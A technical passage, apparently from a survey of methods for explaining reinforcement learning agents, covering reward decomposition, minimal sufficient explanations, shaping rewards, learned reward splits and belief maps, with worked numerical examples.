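If every difference is positive, $a_1$ is better on every component and has no disadvantages to outweigh. Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty in this case. Taken literally, their formula would keep the largest positive reason, because the sum must be greater than $d$, which is 0 here, and an empty set sums to 0. A program therefore has to handle this case separately, and its output should make clear that an empty explanation means $a_1$ is better on every component, not that the explanation is missing.

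The strict inequality causes a similar problem in the negative set. With differences of +5, +2 and −5, both positive reasons are necessary and $v = 5$, but the only negative reason has magnitude 5, so no set of negative reasons exceeds $v$. Such ties are rare in learned estimates but can occur with the rewards in a small grid.

### Assuming the worst about omitted reasons

The idea of a minimal sufficient explanation comes from planning, where a program calculates the best policy from known transition probabilities instead of learning it by trial and error. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) wanted to justify a program's recommendations to people who know nothing about expected reward. They wrote the value of the best policy as a sum of terms $\lambda_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is a value that one part of the reward can take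 and $\lambda_i$ is the expected number of times the policy collects it, with later times discounted.

Their explanation is the smallest set $E$ of terms that proves the recommended action better than every alternative. For an omitted term they keep the frequency but replace the reward with the lowest value, $r_i^{\min}$, that this part of the reward can take:

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \lambda_i r_i^{\min} > Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

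Suppose the recommended route is worth 9 for reaching the goal and −1 for fuel, the fuel component can be as low as −5, and the best alternative has a Q-value of 5. If the explanation mentions only the goal, the formula uses the lowest possible fuel value and gives $9 - 5 = 4$, which is less than the alternative's 5. The explanation must therefore include fuel, even though the route's actual total of 8 is well above 5. Juozapaitis and colleagues object that using the worst case makes explanations longer than necessary. An MSX uses the values the agent predicted for the negative reasons, since the agent's preference depends on those.

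Even so, the explanations that Khan and colleagues generated were short. Their first program recommended pairs of elective courses to computer science students, using transition probabilities from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. Its explanations could have up to four terms, but one was enough in 134 of the states they tested and two in the other 48. The second program prompted people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. In 382 randomly generated states, its explanations needed between two and six of the 19 possible terms. Explanations needed more terms when the decision was close. In the course program, the second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent as much as the best when one term was enough, and 81 per cent when two were needed.

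These explanations describe the recommended action, whereas an RDX describes how two actions differ. One explanation in the handwashing program for doing nothing was that it was likely to lead to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times, more than any other action, and to a step without a prompt about 12.71 times, "as high as any other action". The program uses this last phrase whenever the recommended action has the highest frequency but less than twice the next highest. A caregiver reading it can't tell whether the alternatives are equally good or only half as good. An RDX would show a bar of zero if they were equally good and a long bar if they were half as good.

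Khan and colleagues showed 37 students three of the program's recommendations each, with explanations. The students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of those. Many wanted to know why the recommended courses were better than the ones they would have picked, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to report the same terms for the student's choice. But the program still selects terms by their importance to the recommended action, so it can leave out the main advantage of the student's choice, which the negative set of an MSX is meant to show.

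### Agents that choose by named predictions

An RDX needs a reward with several parts, which many tasks don't have. If the only reward in a game is 1 for winning, the RDX has a single bar. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) replaces the reward components with any future quantities a designer can name, such as the damage each type of soldier will do to each base.

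Their embedded self-prediction model calculates a Q-value in two stages. One network takes the state and action and predicts how much of each named quantity will accumulate if the agent follows its policy afterwards. A second network, the combining function $C$, turns the list of predictions into a Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Here $F$ stands for the named quantities, which Lin and colleagues call features, and $Q_F$ for the predictions. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its choice depends on the predictions by construction. Ordinary reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward components and $C$ adds them up.

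Training resembles that of a deep Q-network. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ and features $F$, the algorithm finds the greedy action $a'$ in the next state and sets two targets:

$$y_F = F + \gamma\, Q'_F(s',a'), \qquad y_Q = r + \beta\, Q'(s',a')$$

The discounts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can differ, and the primes on $Q'_F$ and $Q'$ mark older copies of the networks. The first target trains only the prediction network, and the second trains only the combining function. If the second target could also change the prediction network, an output labelled "damage from marines" might come to represent some other quantity that helps predict wins.

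The design is circular because the predictions and the policy depend on each other. For a tabular version, Lin and colleagues prove that the policy becomes optimal and the predictions come arbitrarily close to the correct values. The proof requires features that carry enough information and a long enough interval between updates of the older copies. It is not known whether learning still converges when the copies are updated at every step.

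The combining function also makes the explanation harder to calculate. When $C$ is a sum, a difference of 2 in a component contributes 2 to the difference in Q-values. When $C$ is a neural network, the contribution depends on the other predictions. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method for finding how much each input contributes to a network's output. It moves in a straight line from the foil's predictions to the preferred action's predictions and averages the slope of $C$ along the way. If $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the predictions for the preferred action and the foil, the weight of feature $i$ is

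$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(X_b + \alpha(X_a - X_b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature gives bars that add up to the difference in Q-values.

Suppose an agent multiplies its predicted chance of escape by the gold it expects to carry. Running now gives a 0.9 chance with 8 pieces of gold, for a Q-value of 7.2. Waiting gives a 0.5 chance with 10 pieces, for a Q-value of 5. The weight for escape is the average amount of gold along the line between the two actions' predictions, 9, and the weight for gold is the average chance of escape, 0.7. The bars are $9 \times 0.4 = 3.6$ for escape and $0.7 \times (-2) = -1.4$ for gold, which add up to running's lead of 2.2. Lin and colleagues shorten the list with an MSX and keep only its positive set, which in this example is the chance of escape.

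Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its bars add up to the difference in Q-values, but more than one set of bars can do so. Changing the chance of escape first and the gold second would give 4 and −1.8, which also add up to 2.2. The agent does prefer running because of these two predictions, but the amount attributed to each depends partly on the method of calculation.

### What the predictions revealed

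Lin and colleagues tested the model in Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Tug of War. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Tug of War is a strategy game the researchers built in StarCraft 2. Players buy buildings that send soldiers along a top or bottom lane, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. Depending on the budget, an agent can choose from tens to thousands of possible purchases at each decision.

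Over 10 training runs, the agents did as well as ordinary deep Q-networks in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole. In Tug of War, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with, while a network of the same shape that received no training on the features failed to learn. Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' predictions with the results of simulated runs and found that the errors were small by the end of training. In Cart Pole, the errors started low because an agent early in training drops the pole at once, which makes its future easy to predict. They rose sharply as the agent improved, then fell.

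The explanations revealed errors in an agent that had scored highly. In one Cart Pole state, the cart was close to the right edge of the track and the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. When Lin and colleagues gave the agent the mirror image of that state, it pushed left again, towards the nearby left edge. The MSX showed that the agent was trying to keep the pole upright and gave too little weight to the edge. Lin and colleagues presume that the agent had rarely been in that situation during training.

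In a Tug of War game against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and bought only one building there, although it could afford more. The bars showed that it expected buying more to improve its defence, but expected a greater advantage from saving the money for an attack in the top lane. The agent lost. Its training opponent had never beaten it with an attack like the one in the bottom lane, so Lin and colleagues suggest training against more varied opponents.

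The researchers chose and interpreted these cases themselves. The cases are good evidence that the bars can reveal a specific mistake, but they don't show how often this happens. In both cases, the researchers had already seen that the action was wrong.

### The answer depends on the foil

A reason for an action can become a reason against it when the action is compared with a different alternative. Suppose the racing agent can also brake, and braking is worth 5 for progress and 0 for crashes.

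| Foil | Progress bar for swerving | Crash bar for swerving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight on | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Braking | +4 | −1 | +3 |

Swerving gives up progress for safety compared with driving straight on, and does the opposite compared with braking. Both explanations are correct, but someone who saw only the first would think the agent is more cautious than it is.

Lin and colleagues found the same effect in Lunar Lander. When the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise, their agent preferred the main engine to all three alternatives. The MSX contained only the prediction of a safe landing when the foil was the left engine, and only velocity when the foil was doing nothing. The right engine was almost as good as the main engine, and the slight preference came from distance to the pad and right-leg contact, which Lin and colleagues call more arbitrary. With a combining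 function, the weights also depend on the foil, so the same difference in a prediction can count for more against one foil than against another.

Juozapaitis and colleagues' interface replays a saved run and shows the RDX and MSX for any two actions the user chooses at any step. If the user expected a different action, that action is a sensible foil. The second-best action is easy to find automatically, but it tends to produce the smallest differences. An RDX covers the effect of taking a different action for only one step, because both Q-values assume that the agent returns to its usual policy afterwards. Comparing two whole policies requires a different calculation.

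When actions are continuous, there is no obvious list of alternatives. In the earlier throttle example, the component values are $4a$ for speed and $-a^2$ for fuel. Suppose the actor chooses 0.5. Against a foil of 0.4, the bars are +0.40 for speed and −0.09 for fuel. Against a foil of zero, they are +2 and −0.25. The bars shrink as the foil approaches the chosen setting, until they show only how steeply each component value changes with the throttle.

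Against a foil of 1, the bars are −2 and +0.75. Their sum is negative, so the critic assigns the foil a higher value than the action the actor chose. No set of positive reasons can outweigh the disadvantage, so no MSX exists. This can't happen with an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Lu and colleagues avoided choosing an arbitrary foil for their robots by using the action that would be best for each component alone. Finding that action required a finite set of pixels to search.

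### Differences smaller than the error

The bars are differences between learned estimates, so a short bar may reflect only estimation error. This problem is worst when two actions have similar values, because large component values can then differ by very little. An MSX can also change abruptly when an estimate changes. In the braking example, if the lap-time difference were −7.9 instead of −10, the disadvantage would fall to 8.9. Crashes alone would then outweigh it, and the MSX would no longer include contact penalties.

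How much an error in the value estimates matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If a greedy agent brakes because it overestimates the danger of a crash, the bars correctly show why it braked, because its estimates determined its choice, but they give a wrong forecast of what braking would achieve.

One way to measure the error is to train several networks and see how far they disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does this for whole Q-values, to make an agent more cautious rather than to explain it. The same calculation would work for an RDX. With $K$ networks, where network $k$ gives the difference $\Delta_c^{(k)}$, the bar and its variance would be

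$$\bar\Delta_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \Delta_c^{(k)}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K \big(\Delta_c^{(k)} - \bar\Delta_c\big)^2$$

The two actions' values should be subtracted within each network before the results are combined. Suppose that three networks give crash values of −1, −3 and −5 for swerving and −6, −8.5 and −9.5 for driving straight on. Their estimates of the road's danger differ, but the differences between the two actions are 5, 5.5 and 4.5, so the bar is 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the errors for the two actions as independent would give a standard deviation of about 2.7. Agreement between networks doesn't prove that they are accurate, because several networks trained with HRA's rule could all wrongly count rewards that no single policy can collect.

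Other recent methods come close to putting error bars on an RDX. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns a full probability distribution for each part of the return, but the algorithm finds the parts itself, so the bars would have no labels. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) explains the variance of the return, but divides it among the features that the agent observes rather than among kinds of reward.

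A distribution of returns shows how much individual outcomes vary, which is separate from estimation error. A bar shows an expected difference, which can be accurate even when outcomes vary widely. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates the two by training several networks that each predict a distribution. Disagreement between the networks measures estimation error, and the spread of their average distribution measures the randomness of the environment. More training can reduce only the estimation error.

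Learned distributions can also be badly wrong. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) tested whether they identify the safer of two actions in Atari games, using simulated runs to establish which action was safer. In Breakout, a standard method called QR-DQN picked the safer action 81 per cent of the time in the states where its estimated risk was highest, compared with 44 per cent for choosing the action with the higher average return. In the corresponding states in Seaquest, QR-DQN did worse than chance, picking the safer action only 24 to 34 per cent of the time.

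## How the choice of components changes the explanation

A designer who splits a reward into parts has to decide what belongs in each part. Suppose the agent in the racing game loses points for grazing an obstacle. The designer could count grazes as minor crashes, or as lost progress because they slow the car down. Suppose the earlier values counted them as crashes, and the agent expects to lose 4 points to grazes if it drives straight on and none if it swerves. Moving grazes to the progress component changes the bars as follows.

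| Grazes count as | Progress: swerve | Progress: straight on | Progress bar | Crashes: swerve | Crashes: straight on | Crash bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 9 | 11 | −2 | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Lost progress | 9 | 7 | +2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

Swerving's total value is 3 higher in both rows, so the agent swerves either way. In the first row, it gives up progress for safety. In the second, swerving is better on both components and the MSX is empty.

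The same thing happens with any function $g(s,a)$ that a designer adds to one component and subtracts from another:

$$R_1' = R_1 + g, \qquad R_2' = R_2 - g$$

The total reward stays the same, and so do the total Q-values and the optimal policy. But if $Q_g$ is the Q-value that counts only $g$, the bars become

$$\Delta_1' = \Delta_1 + \big[Q_g(s,a_1) - Q_g(s,a_2)\big], \qquad \Delta_2' = \Delta_2 - \big[Q_g(s,a_1) - Q_g(s,a_2)\big]$$

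In the example, $g$ is the graze penalty, and the bracket is $0 - (-4) = 4$. But $g$ does not have to be sensible. If it were 100 for swerving in this state and 0 otherwise, and the car never returned to this state, the bars would be +98 and −95.

The agent acts the same way under every split of the reward, so watching it can't settle which split is right. Watching it learn doesn't help either, at least for a tabular drQ agent, because the total estimates receive the same updates under every split. With the same random draws, the agent makes the same mistakes in the same order. HRA is an exception, since a different split can change how it acts.

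The number of components also affects the explanation. If one action leads another by 6 on speed but trails it by 5 on distance, merging the two components produces a single bar of +1, which hides a large trade-off.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Shaping rewards are the clearest case of a component that can be large and still leave no bar. A designer adds them to speed up learning, for example by paying the agent for every step towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to do this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the discounted change in the score at each step:

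$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from the last:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the value of the shaping component in state $s$ is $-\Phi(s)$, whatever the agent does next. In the solutions to a problem set from Stanford's CS234 course, the optimal Q-value with shaping likewise equals the original one minus $\Phi(s)$, so shaping doesn't change which action has the highest value.

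In the corridor, suppose the potentials are 0 for the upper square, 1 for the middle and 2 for the lower, with a discount of 0.9. Going down from the middle square gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$. Leaving through the exit then gives −2, discounted to −1.8, for a total of −1. Going up first gives −1, and the three later steps add discounted rewards of 0.81, 0.65 and −1.46, which sum to zero. Both totals are −1, so the shaping bar is zero.

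This holds for exact values. A learned critic may still produce a shaping bar, but the whole bar is estimation error, so an engineer can use it as an easy test of the critic. The bars also can't show how shaping affected the agent's learning speed, though that effect may have been large.

### Which rewards govern the lunar lander

In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used components for crashing, landing and fuel, and split the shaping reward into four more: a stable angle, contact between the legs and the ground, closeness to the pad, and low speed. They were surprised to find that the shaping rewards almost entirely governed the choices of the drDQN and drSARSA agents. In one state near the pad, they expected avoiding a crash to matter most, but the MSX for firing the main engine rather than doing nothing consisted mainly of speed and distance to the pad. They report that other decisions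 generally looked the same, but give no counts.

These bars don't vanish because Lunar Lander doesn't use the formula of Ng, Harada and Russell. The standard code, from OpenAI's Gym library, computes a score that falls with distance, speed and tilt and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. At each step it pays the plain change in that score, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, without discounting the new score. That is the same as paying the discounted change plus a little extra:

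$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The final potential isn't zero either. On the last step, the code replaces the whole reward with +100 or −100, so the agent keeps whatever score it had built up. If $T$ is now the number of steps that pay shaping, the value of the shaping component is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{j-1}\Phi(s_j)\Big]$$

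The first term is the same for both actions, so it cancels out of the bar. The weights of the other two terms always add up to 1, so the bar shows the difference between two weighted averages of future scores. At the discount of 0.99 that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, the final-potential term has a weight of 0.37 if the episode has 100 steps left and 0.05 if it has 300.

Suppose firing the main engine keeps the speed score 20 points higher for the next 30 steps, after which the flights with and without firing are identical. The speed bar is then $20 \times (1 - 0.99^{30})$, or about 5.2. Suppose firing also raises the chance of a safe landing, 50 steps away, from 98 to 99 per cent. That adds only about 0.6 to the landing bar and 0.6 to the crash bar.

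Juozapaitis and colleagues were right that shaping can determine what the agent does, if their modified simulator kept the standard shaping rule. The extra term $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ is a real reward for being slow and close to the pad, and it can change which policy is best. If the speed bar gives one action the highest total value, a greedy agent chooses that action because of speed.

An RDX changes only one action, and a good agent can recover from one idle step, so the two actions have almost equal crash values however bad a crash would be. This small difference doesn't show that the agent gives little weight to crashing. Low speed also helps the craft avoid crashing, and both agents landed safely nearly every time.

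A better test would be to train a second agent with the discounted formula and a final potential of zero. Its shaping bars, if computed exactly, would be zero, and any difference between the two agents' flights would show what the undiscounted shaping had changed. Juozapaitis and colleagues believe that reward decomposition is the only way to notice that shaping dominates, but this comparison would be a more direct test of the narrower question of whether shaping has distorted the policy.

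### Letting an algorithm find the components

Many environments return only a total reward, and several researchers have trained networks to split it into components. The components must add up to the total, but infinitely many useless splits also meet this requirement, such as two equal halves, or the whole reward in one component and nothing in the other. Each method therefore needs an extra rule for what counts as a good split.

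Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, propose that an agent should be able to obtain each component without obtaining the others, and that no component should be trivial. For each component $i$ they consider $\pi_i$, the policy that is best for that component alone, and prefer splits with a large value of

$$\sum_i V_{\pi_i,i}(s) - \sum_{i \neq j} V_{\pi_j,i}(s)$$

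averaged over states. Here $V_{\pi_j,i}$ is the amount of component $i$ that an agent collects while pursuing component $j$.

In the earlier example with two exits, splitting the reward into gold and treasure scores $10 + 15 - 0 = 25$. Splitting it into equal halves scores zero, because both policies lead to the treasure and each receives as much of the other's component as of its own. The component rewards need some limit, however, or a pointless split can score highly. For example, one component could give 110 for the gold exit and −100 for the treasure exit, while the other gives −100 and 115. The totals are still 10 and 15, but this split scores 425.

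To estimate these values, Grimm and Singh's method has to restart the environment many times from the same state. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by learning the components during ordinary training, with an extra training term that favors components that would choose different actions. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, one of two components was larger when the submarine surfaced with divers or to get oxygen, and the other was larger when it shot sharks. When the researchers used only the first component to choose actions, the submarine stayed near the surface. With only the second, it hunted sharks and soon ran out of oxygen.

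*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) chooses components by a rule that doesn't depend on any policy. Each component should need as little information about the state as possible, but also something that the others don't need. The test case is a grid with a treasure that gives a reward of 2 and a moving monster that gives a reward of −2. A treasure component needs only the positions of the agent and the treasure, and a monster component needs only those of the agent and the monster. Splitting the total reward into equal halves breaks the rule because each half needs all three positions.

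They trained the network on the total reward alone and compared its two outputs with the true parts:

| Event | True treasure reward | Predicted | True monster reward | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 2 | 1.85 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Monster | 0 | −0.14 | −2 | −1.86 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Both at once | 2 | 1.92 | −2 | −1.84 |

In the last row, the total reward is zero whether the agent meets the treasure and the monster together or meets neither.

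Even so, more than one split satisfies the rule. Any function of the agent's own position can be added to the monster component and subtracted from the treasure component. Both components already depend on the agent's position, so they need the same information as before and satisfy the rule equally well, but the bars can change by any amount. In the first three rows of the table, the errors in the two predictions nearly cancel, as one would expect if a little reward had moved from one component to the other. The network still came close to the true split, so something else about the network or its training must have favored that split.

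The separation was rougher in Atari games. In Gopher, a farmer earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. When the farmer caught a gopher, the hole component received between 0.21 and 0.24 of the reward, more than it received when the farmer filled a hole.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *RD2* (2020), one reviewer objected that the method is "dynamics-blind" because it considers which features predict the reward at the current step but not how the state changes afterwards. This matters for explanation because the bars show long-run values. If meeting the monster delays the agent, the value of the treasure component depends on the monster's position, even though the treasure reward doesn't. The same reviewer found the interpretable components in Atari games encouraging and raised the paper's score after the researchers replied to other concerns.

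*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also shows which parts of the state each component depends on. For every component, a network learns a mask that hides part of the state. What remains visible must be enough to predict the component's reward, and it should be small and overlap little with what the other masks leave visible. One version, R-Mask, finds the components from the total reward. Another, Q-Mask, receives the true components and learns only the masks.

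In Gopher, R-Mask's masks picked out the farmer and the gopher. Lu and colleagues tested whether the masks keep the information the agent needs by counting how often decisions based on the masked state matched those based on the full state. They matched 85 per cent of the time in Gopher but only 66 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the requirements for small and separate masks, the Ms. Pac-Man figure rose to 88 per cent, so the neater explanation had left out information that the agent's decisions depended on. Lu and colleagues say that rewards which depend on each other are harder to predict. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating an energy pill earns points and also makes the ghosts edible.

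With all these methods, someone still has to name the components. Lu and colleagues had to check by hand, after training, which of R-Mask's outputs was the gopher reward. Such a name is a hypothesis based on the states someone has examined, and the output may behave differently in other states. A learned component is meaningful if people can use its name to predict correctly when it produces reward in new states, including states where several rewards arrive together. The table for the monster and the treasure is that kind of check, but it required the true components, which an engineer who needs these methods doesn't have.

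Even correctly named components don't fully explain an agent's value estimates. Lu and colleagues also trained an ordinary decomposed agent on Gopher's true components and mapped which pixels most affected each component value. For the hole-filling component, the map highlighted the scoreboard, which changes only after the farmer has earned the reward.

### Asking a language model to split the reward

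The components are often already in the reward function's code and only need to be separated. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to do this, as part of a system that answers questions about a trained agent in plain language. When a user asks what the agent expects to achieve, GPT-4.1 rewrites the reward function to return several numbers instead of one and names each of them. The system then simulates the future from the current state and records each component's reward over time. This works for an agent that has already been trained and doesn't require a new critic.

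Kim and colleagues tested the system on a plant with four connected water tanks, where the agent controls two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. The reward is minus the sum of the squared error in each lower tank's level and a penalty for sudden changes to the pumps. The model split this into two tracking components and one for control effort. This was easy because the code already added up three separate terms. A reward that multiplies speed by stability has no obvious split into a sum, so the model would have to make one up.

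The system runs the rewritten code, and if it crashes, a second copy of the model suggests a repair. A third copy is meant to check that generated code does what the user wanted, but its instructions cover only alternative policies. Kim and colleagues measured failures only for those policies, using ten requests, seven rounds and up to ten attempts at each request. They also report that GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation for about 97 per cent of 90 test questions. Neither test covers splitting a reward, so it is unknown how often the model does this wrongly.

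A program could easily check part of the answer by running the old and new reward functions on thousands of recorded steps and comparing the old total with the sum of the new parts. This would catch a term that the model had dropped or counted twice, but not one that it had put in the wrong component, since moving reward between components never changes the sum.

The model's explanation can also be wrong when the split is correct. For the action at 4,000 seconds, its explanation was that the agent mainly aimed to reduce the error in the second tank, because that component had the largest negative reward just afterwards. But the target levels change every 800 seconds, including at that moment, so the error would have been large whatever the pumps did. Showing that the agent acted to reduce this error would have required comparing the action with a foil.

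### The designer's own terms

A reward can be split in many ways, and the best reply to this problem is that an explanation doesn't need a uniquely correct split. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the terms a designer has already written separately. Once the code fixes these terms, the question "how much does the fuel penalty favor this action?" has a definite answer. The designer knows what the fuel penalty includes and can change it if its contribution looks wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues, for example, lowered the weight of the falling penalty to get their robot moving. A learned component with a cleaner mathematical definition would have been less useful to them, because no line of the reward code corresponds to it.

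This reply works best for the person who wrote the reward. A passenger who sees a crash bar of +1 for swerving may assume that driving straight on is almost as safe, when the designer has counted grazes as lost progress rather than as crashes. Such readers need each component's definition along with its bar, and a warning if moving an item that could fit in more than one component would reverse a bar's sign.

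## Explaining a value by the future it predicts

Component values show what kinds of reward an agent expects, but not which states it expects to pass through or when the rewards will arrive. Someone who asks why a taxi turned south may want to know where it is going next. Several methods address such questions by attaching a predicted future to the Q-value. Some record that future while the agent learns, and others simulate it afterwards.

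### Two routes with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can recover the expected future from Q-values alone. In their example, an agent makes two moves, each up or down, with no discounting. The first move brings no reward, and the second brings 2 if it repeats the first and 1 if it doesn't. The optimal Q-values are as follows.

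| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| After going up | 2 | 1 |
| After going down | 1 | 2 |

In an example where an agent can go up twice or down twice, the starting state has a value of 2 under either plan. Yau and colleagues prove more generally that if a problem has more than one optimal policy, no method applied after training can work out the agent's intended future. They conclude that one can't predict an agent's future by training a model on other agents with similar Q-values.

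The theorem's wording is broader than its proof supports, because the proof concerns a single value and the whole table contains more information. Anyone who knows where each action leads can use the table to follow the greedy actions. After going up, for example, the agent goes up again. The table leaves open only how the agent breaks the tie at the start, which is part of its policy. With the policy and a model of the environment, one can simulate what follows any action, however many optimal policies there are. Yau and colleagues compare their method with such simulations.

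In another way, the ambiguity extends beyond the theorem, because many different futures can give the same Q-value even when only one policy is optimal, as with the 0.81 in the corridor example.

Simulation shows what the policy does in the environment as modelled now, but it can't recover the experience that produced the value estimates. The agent may have learned its Q-values from too little data, or in an environment that has since changed. Explaining why the estimates came out as they did requires a record from training.

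### Recording expected visits during training

Yau and colleagues keep such a record, which they call a belief map. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the map $H(s,a)$ has an entry for every state-action pair. The entry is the number of times the agent expects to visit that pair after taking $a$ in $s$, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning corrects $Q(s,a)$, the algorithm also corrects the map:

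$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \eta\,[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is 1 for the pair just visited and 0 for all others. The formula is the Q-learning update with this indicator in place of the reward.

In the corridor with a discount of 0.9, the finished map for going up from the middle square has four entries above zero: 1 for that step, 0.9 for going down from the upper square, 0.81 for going down from the middle square, and 0.73 for going down from the lower square. These entries show the detour. Only the last step brings a reward of 1, and the others bring none, so the Q-value is 0.73.

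A map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results always gives the Q-value:

$$\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} H(s,a)[\tilde s,\tilde a]\; R(\tilde s,\tilde a) = Q(s,a)$$

The reward must depend only on the state and action. In blackjack, the reward also depends on the dealer's cards, so Yau and colleagues added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

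They prove consistency by induction. If the map and the Q-values all start at zero, the equation holds at the start. Now suppose that it holds before an update. Multiplying the new map by the rewards turns $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ into $r$, $H(s',a^*)$ into $Q(s',a^*)$ and the old $H(s,a)$ into the old $Q(s,a)$. The total is

$$(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\,]$$

which is the new Q-value. The equation therefore holds throughout training, even while the Q-values are still wrong.

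But consistency is a weak test of the predicted future. In the corridor, it constrains only the entry for the rewarded step. The check multiplies every other entry by a reward of zero, so a map with absurd numbers of visits elsewhere would also pass. The reason to trust the other entries is that the map is learned from the same steps as the Q-values, by the same rule.

The guarantee does not hold for deep networks. Yau and colleagues point out that a network starts with random weights, so the map and the Q-values disagree from the start. In a table, the effect of random initial values fades as learning converges. The second part of the proof also fails for networks, because an update for one state changes the outputs for others, and the map and Q-value networks change in different ways. In a task where a taxi fetches a passenger, the contrasts between a deep network's maps were fuzzier than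 those from a table but showed similar routes.

Size is another obstacle. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, or 3,000 state-action pairs, so a full set of maps would have nine million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting visits to a few named concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess.

Yau and colleagues' blackjack example shows what a record from training can add. They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past experience, using a hand where the player held 7 and the dealer showed 5. For each agent, they plotted the belief map for taking another card beside a simulation of what would happen. The poorly trained agent's map gave more weight to going bust, which they give as the reason it stops taking cards early. No single card can bust a hand of 7, so the extra busts must come from later cards. A simulation would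 miss this mistaken expectation because it deals from the real deck. The comparison covers only one starting hand, but it connects the agent's early stopping to what it learned in training.

The map and the simulation can differ even when the agent hasn't learned anything false. In Cart Pole, the simulation followed a single path while the map spread over many states. Yau and colleagues think this is because their agent received only a coarse version of the cart's position and motion, so each input covered many situations with different futures.

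Subtracting one action's map from another's shows how their futures differ. In the taxi task, the top two actions at one point led to different but equally good routes, so ties like the one in the theorem occur in practice.

### Splitting a value by time

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it shows where the agent expects to go but not directly when. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time step instead. Their temporal reward decomposition replaces the single number with a list:

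$$Q^{\text{TRD}}(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[r_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}],\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[r_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge N}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

All the expectations are conditional on the agent taking $a$ in $s$ and then following its policy. The last entry covers everything after the first $N$ steps. The entries add up to the Q-value for the same reason that component values do.

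Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Route | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes bring 4 points in total, and the drone goes down only because the coins arrive sooner.

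After each step, the training target for the first entry is the reward just received. The target for each later entry is $\gamma$ times the previous entry for the next state, except that the final entry's target is $\gamma$ times the sum of the next state's last two entries. All targets use the next action with the highest total, as in drQ. Training on the total alone didn't produce the right entries, which is unsurprising since many different lists have the same sum. Grouping several steps into each entry lets the list cover more of the future without getting longer.

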